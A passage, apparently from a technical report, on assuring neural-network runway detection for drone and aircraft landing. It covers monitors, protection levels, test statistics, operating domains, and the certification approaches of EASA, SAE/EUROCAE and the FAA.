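If the uncertainties are right and no corner is badly wrong, the total exceeds a limit t with probability

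e^(−t/2).

A limit of 13.8 would reject one good image in 1,000, or one every 33 seconds at 30 images a second. A limit of 23 would reject one in 100,000 but miss larger faults.

The totals for ordinary validation images closely followed this theory. The team then simulated a mistake its network had made, which placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible position fits two correct corners and two that are 184 metres out, and the resulting totals were clearly separate from those for ordinary images. This is good evidence that the check works against that kind of mistake, but the test did not measure how often the check would miss the mistakes a network would make in service.

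The check also relies on the network's own uncertainty estimates, so it rejects good positions when those estimates are too small and accepts bad ones when they are too large.

Some faults will pass any check, so the landing system also needs a limit on how wrong an accepted position could be, known in satellite navigation as a protection level. If this level exceeds the error the operation can tolerate, the aircraft must use another source of position. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated protection levels for a simulated camera approaching a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with random errors of 1 pixel.

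| Position along the approach path | Protection level |
|---|---|
| 2 km away, four corners | More than 700 metres |
| 2 km away, four corners, with orientation from another sensor | Less than 140 metres |
| 1 km away, four corners | More than 400 metres |
| 1 km away, 30 points along the runway | Less than 26 metres |

At 2 kilometres, the error limit using only the runway's four corners is more than a third of the distance to the runway. Taking the orientation from motion sensors divides that limit by about five, and the sideways and vertical limits fall to about 2.5 and 6 metres. Using more points also helps, but the calculation assumes that their errors are independent.

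### Flight trials

All these numbers come from image collections or simulated geometry, and Valentin and colleagues list validation on real-world images as future work. The flight evidence comes from other systems. Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops neural networks for aircraft, tested its visual landing system in Florida in March 2021 with FAA staff on board, according to a company release carried by AVweb (2022). Avionics maker Avidyne provided the aircraft. The FAA published the resulting 140-page report in May 2022.

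Daedalean's system finds a runway from far away and gives the aircraft's position relative to it until touchdown. At the time, it was meant to assist a pilot. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) describes a video Daedalean released of eight landings in one day. Some were on runways that the network had seen in training and others were on new ones, which would quickly expose a system that works only on familiar runways. But with only eight landings, even if the system worked every time, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, and the upper bound for the new runways alone would be higher.

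Daedalean explains that the project also examined whether "learning assurance", which means controlling and documenting how developers collect data and train a network, could satisfy the FAA's intent. The company had earlier worked with EASA on two reports about adapting design assurance to machine learning. In the same period, Airbus fitted an airliner test aircraft with cameras and computers for its Autonomous Taxi, Takeoff, and Landing project, for which Acubed trained a network to find the runway.

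The flights test the network with real cameras, vibration and sunlight, which image collections reproduce imperfectly. The team can also use the flights to check the simulated images, as was done for the X-62A and Swift, by recording the aircraft's true position throughout and comparing the network's errors in flight with those in simulation.

### Working back from a safety target

Safety engineers start from the accident they want to prevent. Suppose that a drone lands by camera and a monitor checks the position. A crash requires a misleading position that the monitor fails to catch. If the position is misleading in 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those, the hazard occurs in

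1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

approaches. A target of 1 in 100,000 thus leaves the camera system a requirement of at most one misleading position in 1,000 approaches, which takes 3,000 clean approaches to show at 95% confidence instead of 300,000.

As with any monitored function, the multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. The invented example below, in which 1% of approaches are in fog, shows how large the error can be.

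| | Share of approaches | Misleading positions | Missed by the monitor | Undetected, per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| All approaches | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | About 25 |

Both overall rates are the same as in the first calculation. A test team would measure the 1% miss rate if it inserted faults evenly into approaches in all weather conditions. But real faults cluster in fog, where the monitor is also weakest, so the hazard rate is 25 times the product of the two rates, or about 1 in 4,000 approaches.

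The team could forbid camera landings in fog, which would leave 0.25 undetected cases per 100,000 approaches if the drone reliably recognised fog. It could also add a monitor that does not use the camera, such as a radio altimeter or a satellite receiver, which would help much more than a second neural network using the same image. Either way, the team has to measure both rates separately in each condition rather than rely on overall averages.

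### From one approach to one image

Developers have to convert a requirement for a whole approach into a limit on how often the network may be wrong on a single image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive such a limit for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a no-entry sign. That task is simpler than landing because the network either detects a sign or misses it.

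The failure counts as minor, since pilots also look for the signs themselves. After dividing the target among the possible causes, Pai allows the network to miss a sign in at most 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

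C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the target at p = 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, where the chance is about 5 in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

The result assumes that the frames are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. They show the same sign from almost the same angle in the same light, so if glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, all 12 frames succeed or fail together, and the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

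Pai acknowledges the problem and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying it, which requires real sequences of related images. Pai is right about verification, but a network can meet the 10% figure and still leave the system far short of its target, so developers also need to test complete taxi operations. Showing a miss rate below 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 15,000 independent operations without a missed sign.

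### Why a long video is a small test

Pai also calculates how many test images are needed. To be 99.9% sure that the miss rate in the test is within ε of the true rate, a developer needs

n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2ε²)

independent images. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, this comes to 26,393.

A camera that takes 30 images a second would collect that many in 15 minutes. Those images would show one or two places on one day, however, and would be almost worthless as evidence about other airports. Statisticians estimate the loss from the correlation ρ between errors in the same video. A video of m frames is worth about

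m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. A one-minute approach has 1,800 frames. With a modest correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent images, and the developer would need around 2,650 approaches to match the 26,393. Filming at twice the frame rate would add almost nothing. Flying to another airport, or to the same one in different weather, adds far more.

Pai's example has a lenient target because the failure is minor. The target would be much stricter for an aircraft that lands itself with nobody ready to take over. The FAA has begun to study systems at the strictest level of design assurance, DAL A, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

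### No complete specification

A requirement such as "locate the corners within two pixels" is easy to test on one image, but it is hard to specify which images it applies to. Engineers would have to decide how much fog, snow, glare or worn paint an image may contain before the network is allowed to fail, and describe those limits precisely enough to check them.

One substitute is a perception contract, which limits how far the network's output may be from the truth in each situation. If the limit holds, engineers can prove that the rest of the system is safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied a contract during operation, in simulated cars that followed another vehicle by camera. The software worked out which true situations were possible given the network's output and acted on the most dangerous. Of 45 scenarios that had ended unsafely,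 the correction kept 33 safe. The contract did not hold in the other 12 because the data it was learned from did not capture every error, a weakness that contracts learned from examples share with the network.

Other researchers replace real images with a mathematical model of what a camera would see, as in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026). The model provides the missing reference and makes proofs possible, but the proofs apply to a real camera only as far as the model reproduces its images.

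### Conditions missing from the data

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. Its images cover the approach from 6 kilometres to 280 metres before the runway. The camera stays within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The collection has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 major airports, drawn from two flight simulators and three sources based on satellite imagery.

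A runway detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other sources. Training on all five sources gave the best overall result. A developer who had trained and tested only in X-Plane would have seen good scores and had no warning that the detector did poorly elsewhere. Five sources are a stronger test than one, but all five are computer-generated, so a detector could still depend on something they share that real camera images lack.

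Limits on the training data also affect performance at the edge of the domain. Bougacha and colleagues tested detectors on runways seen from slightly outside the approach cone. A detector trained only on runways inside the cone found about 56% of them, while one trained on both kinds found about 95%. The second detector also reported more runways outside the cone, which count as false alarms if the system should report only those inside it. Still, a drone pushed off its path by a gust needs to find the runway, so developers have good reason to train detectors beyond the planned operating limits.

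Geometry is easier to cover than weather and lighting. All the images show optimal weather, because some of the sources cannot produce night scenes or bad weather. The team also discarded images in which the runway markings were badly degraded or missing. This removes faults in the satellite pictures, but it may also leave the network with few examples of worn paint. Good results on LARD 2.0 are therefore evidence of performance on clear days, and an operator who wants to land at night, in rain or on snow would need separate data for each.

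### Faults too rare to count

Engineers set the limits in RAIM using decades of records on how often satellites fail. Bruvik and colleagues found no such records for neural networks. They assumed that the network badly misplaces each runway corner in 1 image in 10,000 and left measuring the actual rate to future work. All the protection levels in their simulation depend on this assumption.

Checking it would take about 30,000 independent corner estimates without a serious error. The 2025 study's 1,261 validation images have only about 5,000 corners, and corners in the same image are not independent.

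The monitor is harder to test than the network because testing it requires faults. To show at 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 misleading positions, a team has to test it on 300 of them without a miss. If the network produces one misleading position in every 1,000 approaches, collecting 300 would take about 300,000 approaches. Teams therefore create faults on purpose, such as the 184-metre shift. They can make thousands in an afternoon, but the measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of faults they thought to create. Recording every large error the network makes in ordinary testing, sorted by cause and weather, would provide more realistic examples.

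### Errors that the corners share

The consistency check compares the corners with each other, so it works best when only one is wrong. Valentin and colleagues note that it becomes less effective as the corners' errors become more alike. If all four shift in a way that matches another possible position of the aircraft, they fit that position perfectly and the check accepts them.

Parallel runways are a likely cause. If the aircraft should land on the right runway but the network marks the left one, and both have the same dimensions, all four corners fit an aircraft in a different position. About 64% of the images in LARD 2.0 come from airports with parallel runways. In their 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues painted a coloured square into a corner of the image to tell the network which runway to find. A real system would need a similar instruction and a check against another position source.

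Two faulty corners out of four are also a problem, because a program needs at least three good ones to solve for six unknowns. If faults are independent and each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, two fail together in about 6 images in 100 million, which is small enough to ignore. But suppose that one fault in ten has a cause that also affects a second corner, such as a cloud shadow across the runway's end. Two corners would then be wrong in about 4 images in 100,000, which is four times the 1 in 100,000 risk that Bruvik and colleagues allowed for all undetected errors combined.

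Their method can cover two simultaneous faults if the network marks at least five points, but it then has to consider many more combinations of faults. It also still assumes that each point fails independently. If snow covers a runway edge, 30 points along that edge will not fail independently.

### Inputs unlike the training images

The network's uncertainty estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar images, because it was not trained to estimate its errors on them. A drone could check surrounding conditions such as visibility, but an image can be unfamiliar even in approved conditions. In the 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues instead monitored what happens inside the network.

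The researchers broke down the network's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. Some responded to runway edges, threshold markings or the horizon, and were active at similar rates in all four image sources. Others responded to the look of one source, such as the texture of a simulator. The researchers classed the more consistent half as content and the rest as style. About 82% of the network's output weighting fell on content patterns, which suggests that it relied mostly on the runway. But a second network, trained from scratch, scored 80% even though its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The measure therefore did not distinguish the better network from the worse one, though it may reveal a network that has learned the wrong thing.

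The monitor uses these patterns to check whether the network has found a runway. It needed only 34 of the 512. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time. The images without a runway were cropped from the same pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame, which makes the test fairly easy. An image of a runway half covered by snow would still include the corners and would probably activate some of the familiar patterns, so the monitor might accept it even if the network had placed the corners badly.

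## Drafting rules for learned software: EASA, SAE and EUROCAE, and the FAA

A company that has tested its runway network at new airports, in fog and with deliberate faults still needs to know what evidence an authority will accept. DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, does not settle this for a trained network. EASA has proposed rules for trained networks. A committee run jointly by the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, is drafting an industry standard. The FAA is deciding cases one at a time under a published roadmap.

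### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code, so engineers break each requirement down until a programmer can implement it. For example, "stop the motors only on the ground" might become "stop the motors if two of three sensors detect ground contact for half a second", which takes a few lines of code.

A runway network has a top-level requirement, such as finding the runway's corners to within two pixels, but no written requirements below it. ResNet18, the smallest network in the 2025 runway study, has about 11 million weights, and nobody can say which of them find the runway's edge. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the weights as the lowest-level requirements. The designer cannot derive them from the top-level requirement or check them against it.

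The other difficulty is test coverage. At its stricter levels, DO-178C requires tests that execute every line of code and, at higher levels still, every outcome of each decision. In conventional software, this exposes branches that no test has entered. A neural network, however, runs the same series of multiplications and additions for every image, whatever it shows. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage.

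DO-178C still suits the program that runs the network, because a reviewer can trace its code to a description of the network's arithmetic. There is no such link between that arithmetic and what the network is supposed to do.

### Learning assurance, from operating conditions to a finished model

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished network must meet its requirements and perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA set out the objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024.

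Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with specification down the left side and testing up the right. EASA adds a second V to make a W. In the first half, developers define, train and verify a model. In the second, they install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

The work starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the network must work. Experts can usually give a range for each condition, but they find it harder to describe how the conditions depend on each other, as landing speed depends on the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the domain from recorded operations instead. Each record makes similar conditions count as partly inside the domain. At a distance of d widths from the record, its contribution is

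a = e^(−d²/2),

and two contributions combine as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Suppose a drone has recorded landings at visibilities of 5 and 7 kilometres, and the method uses a width of 1 kilometre. At 6 kilometres, each record contributes 0.61, and together they give 0.85. At 9 kilometres, the combined value is only 0.14. With a threshold of 0.8, a visibility of 6 kilometres is inside the domain and 9 kilometres is outside. The method sets the threshold using held-out data and the share of valid conditions it is allowed to exclude by mistake. It cautiously excludes regions without data, but it cannot account for factors that nobody recorded. If the records omit the angle of the sun, a landing into low sun at 6 kilometres counts as inside.

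Developers then have to show that their data cover the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps and suggests dividing the domain into small boxes to check how much data each contains. A camera's position and orientation take six numbers, so dividing each into ten intervals makes a million boxes. The 110,000 images in LARD 2.0, the public runway collection, could reach at most 11% of them, even before counting weather and light. EASA also sets objectives for accuracy and correct labelling, and wants separate data for training and testing.

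EASA's guidance concentrates on supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that is completed before the network enters service. The developer documents every step from the raw data to the final model, so that an auditor can trace each version to the data that produced it. A developer that wants credit for the training process must qualify the tools it used. EASA prefers to judge the finished model and rely less on the training software.

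### Showing that the model generalises

Verification covers accuracy on independent data, stability when the input changes slightly, and a "quantifiable generalisation bound", which limits how much worse the network may perform across its whole domain than on the data the developer measured.

Suppose that an error means placing a runway corner more than two pixels out, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that the true error rate is within 10 percentage points of the measured one. If the developer measures it on the training images, the simplest bound has to allow for every network that training could have produced. With 11 million weights of 32 bits each, that is 2 to the power of 352 million networks, and the developer needs

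n ≥ (352,000,000 × ln 2 + ln 40) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 12 billion

independent images. On test images that played no part in training, only one network is in question. The first term disappears, and 185 images are enough. More refined bounds for training data exist, and a recent EASA research project, MLEAP, examined practical methods for showing generalisation.

The bound from test images holds only if the images are independent and representative. It also limits only the average failure rate, so the network could always fail in some rare condition and still meet the bound.

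EASA also requires explainability, meaning that engineers can account for the network's outputs well enough to debug it, and that users can understand them well enough to rely on or overrule them. For example, developers can use heatmaps to mark the parts of an image that influenced the result. If they cannot explain the network fully, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### Proving that the installed network matches the trained one

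Developers train neural networks on powerful computers, but a drone's computer may store numbers with fewer digits and add them in a different order. Either difference can change the result. For example, common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 100,000,000 + 1 to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives 1.

A developer could repeat the whole verification on the aircraft's computer, or reproduce the training software's arithmetic operation by operation. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a cheaper method. It has four steps:

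1. Write a description of the trained network that does not depend on the training software, listing every operation and how they connect.
2. For each requirement, calculate how much room the trained network has left.
3. Build the installed version from the description and measure how far its outputs differ from the trained network's.
4. If the largest difference fits into the room left, the requirement also holds for the installed version.

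For the worst error, the last step rests on a simple inequality:

installed error ≤ trained error + difference between the two networks.

Suppose a landing system tolerates errors of up to 5 pixels and the trained network's worst error in testing was 4.2. The installed version may then differ from the trained network by up to 0.8 pixels. Engineers can measure that difference without knowing the correct answers, so they can also compare the two networks on any images recorded in flight.

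A network that classifies needs another calculation. Suppose it gives a delivery pad one score for "clear" and one for "blocked", and installation can shift each score by up to 0.1. The answer can change only where the two scores are less than 0.2 apart. The developer counts all those cases as errors and checks whether the accuracy is still sufficient.

Valot and colleagues' formula for the mean squared error can underestimate how much the error increases after installation. It allows for an increase of ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where ε is the largest difference between the networks and the bias is the average signed error. Errors of +1 and −1 pixel have a bias of 0, so with ε = 0.1 the formula allows for an increase of 0.01. But if installation changes the errors to +1.1 and −1.1, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21. Replacing |bias| with the average size of the errors gives the correct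 limit.

The loosest description of a network gives only the mathematics. Stricter ones also fix the number format, then the order of operations, and finally how each operation uses the processor, at which point the two networks match bit for bit. An exact match needs no margin for differences between them, but engineers have to control details such as how the compiler stores intermediate results.

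Valot and colleagues tried the method on several industrial networks and found that installed versions could keep the verified properties even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer. The guarantee covers only the inputs compared, so an untried input could still cause a larger difference, for example through an overflow. A faithful copy also keeps all the trained network's mistakes. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that if the company later changes the computer, it must work out which parts of the evidence to renew.

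### Monitoring in service

A network can stay the same while its surroundings change, such as when an airport repaints its markings or a supplier alters a camera. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and keep records for oversight and investigations. The FAA would use its existing programme for monitoring aircraft in service.

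Under either approach, errors are harder to detect in service than in testing. The developer knows where the runway is during testing, but the operator needs another source to check the software's output against, such as the satellite position logged during the landing. Without one, the operator will notice mainly the errors that cause a visible problem.

### What each document covers in late 2026

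| | EASA's proposal (NPA 2025-07) | SAE and EUROCAE's draft (ARP6983/ED-324) | FAA's roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published for comment in November 2025, not yet law | Draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026 | Version I, from 2024; a plan, not a rule |
| Uses | AI that assists people or acts under their oversight | Aircraft and air traffic systems | Systems on aircraft, approved project by project |
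| Kinds of learning | Supervised and unsupervised, completed before service | Supervised, completed before service | Any model frozen before service; learning in flight left to research |
| Criticality | Limited at first; EASA's guidance excludes levels A and B | Up to level C | No fixed ceiling, but starting low |
| Small drones | Through later amendments | Yes, if an authority accepts the standard for them | Yes, as a place to gain experience |

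EASA's proposal is a general framework that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations of each field of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

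The proposal sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight. The proposal excludes Level 3, where AI acts with little or no human intervention. A delivery drone that must avoid an aeroplane by itself within seconds fits Level 3 best. The proposal also excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the X-62A's agents and the racing drone Swift. In June, EASA (2026) addressed both Level 3 and reinforcement learning in a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. The concept paper is guidance and is further from becoming law than the proposal.

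EASA lists drone makers among those its rulemaking affects, and it lists the U-space regulation among the rules to amend. EASA slides include detecting objects on a delivery pad among the possible uses of learned software. Until the rules are amended, SORA applies, and it lets a designer declare a low-risk drone safe without any test specific to machine learning.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety functions. This position would rule out learned collision avoidance on a drone whose operator cannot react in time. It makes more sense in a cockpit, where a trained person is present to decide.

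The SAE and EUROCAE committee began work in 2019. According to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and the target for publication was June 2026. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December, with a supplement on use cases and a study of reinforcement learning due in mid-2027. The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules.

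The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft but leaves human factors and information security to separate reports. Its criticality limit excludes a camera system whose failure could crash an airliner. However, the FAA's roadmap suggests that level D, the lowest that affects safety, may be appropriate for drone systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. A network steering a small drone could therefore fall within the draft's scope, even though the same network on an airliner would not.

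The lower level also requires less evidence, since DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. A drone's small size does not justify a lower level for detect and avoid, because a failure there could bring down an aeroplane with people on board.

### How the FAA has handled its first case

The FAA's main tool is the issue paper, which records how an applicant will show that a novel feature meets existing rules. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, used one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company deliberately chose a level D function and gave the FAA the network's design and operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper but did not treat the network's role as one part of a larger system as a reason to relax the required assurance.

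This is a real approval route, but it sets a limited precedent for drones. The Collins network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can presumably supply a reference answer for any input. Like the networks that compress collision-avoidance tables, it avoids the hardest problem of camera perception. A pilot also considers each recommendation before acting on it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about the SAE and EUROCAE draft because it emphasises how developers build a network over how the finished one behaves. The agency has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and evidence:

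- how closely the output agrees with the correct answers in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA's concern is reasonable, since a developer can follow every step and still produce a poor network. An authority therefore needs tests of the finished network, but it also needs evidence of how the developer built it. If the developer used the same mistaken rule to label both the training and the test images, the network will pass the tests, and only a check of how the labels were made would find the fault.

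Later FAA policy is sparse. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency expected in 2024 to issue a statement by the end of the year telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The agency has also sponsored research on alternatives. Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly at GE, developed an approach based on "overarching properties", which has an applicant argue that the intended function is right, that the system performs it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The third claim is the hardest to show for a neural network.

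### Starting small and extending

The FAA, the standards committee and much of industry want to adapt existing assurance methods step by step. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group whose members would include many of the applicants, argues in a policy statement that regulators should write new rules only where existing ones have gaps, and should learn from small applications first. Mistakes in low-criticality systems do little harm, and the approach builds on a process with an excellent record in airliners.

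Experience at level D may reveal little about level B, because a pilot who ignores a bad altitude recommendation prevents harm and may not report the error. Even a million hours without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 3 per million hours on the failure rate, which is 30 times the limit for hazardous failures. The committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Small drones could supply more relevant experience because their networks act without a pilot checking the output.

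### Containing the network

Engineers can instead accept that they cannot fully assure the network and build a conventional system around it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, summarises the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that if a component allows only weak assurance, the architecture should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard that checks the component's outputs or a backup of a different kind. The X-62A's safety trips worked this way.

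A guard needs a condition that is simple to check. A few lines of code can determine whether a drone is about to leave its permitted area, but no comparably simple check can establish that nobody is standing on a delivery pad, because recognising people is the task the network was designed to do. A second network used as the guard might make the same errors as the first. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models in which errors were strongly correlated, even between different companies' models. Errors in vision networks may be less correlated, but a designer would have to measure that before relying on it.

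ARP4754, the standard for aircraft systems, can allow a lower assurance level for one of two independent parts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a neural network is part of a larger system. If the authorities give no credit for a well-built guard that contains the network, adding one will make a drone safer but no easier to approve.

### Approving updates continuously

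The current drafts all assume a frozen network. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and considers learning systems a research topic. EASA does not permit certified systems to learn during operation. This is sensible because a drone that changed itself in flight could lose abilities it had when the authority approved it.

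Frequent retraining on the ground is more practical. A company could collect difficult images from its fleet, retrain the network and send out a new version. Both authorities allow this in principle, but the FAA requires safety assurance for each version, which limits how often a company can update. The agency acknowledges that its methods need to be proportionate to the change.

*Computing on the Fly* (2026) is a report from a workshop of 47 experts from academia, industry and government. In it, Butler, Stewart and colleagues argue that traditional testing becomes infeasible for millions of drones with continuously updated models. They want authorities to approve systems part by part, with formal proofs for critical components and continuous monitoring in place of exhaustive testing before release. They expect such a framework to take four to six years to build.

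Continuous approval would have to deal with the effect of repeated testing. Suppose that an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the release test. If a company submits 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep that chance below 5% over all 20, each test must let an unsafe version through no more than 0.25% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 then takes about 6,000 failure-free trials per version instead of 3,000. The trials must also be new, because if a company retrains on the failed cases, repeating them no longer tests the software on unseen data. For a landing network, each update therefore needs thousands of new landings, or a simulator that the company has validated against real images.
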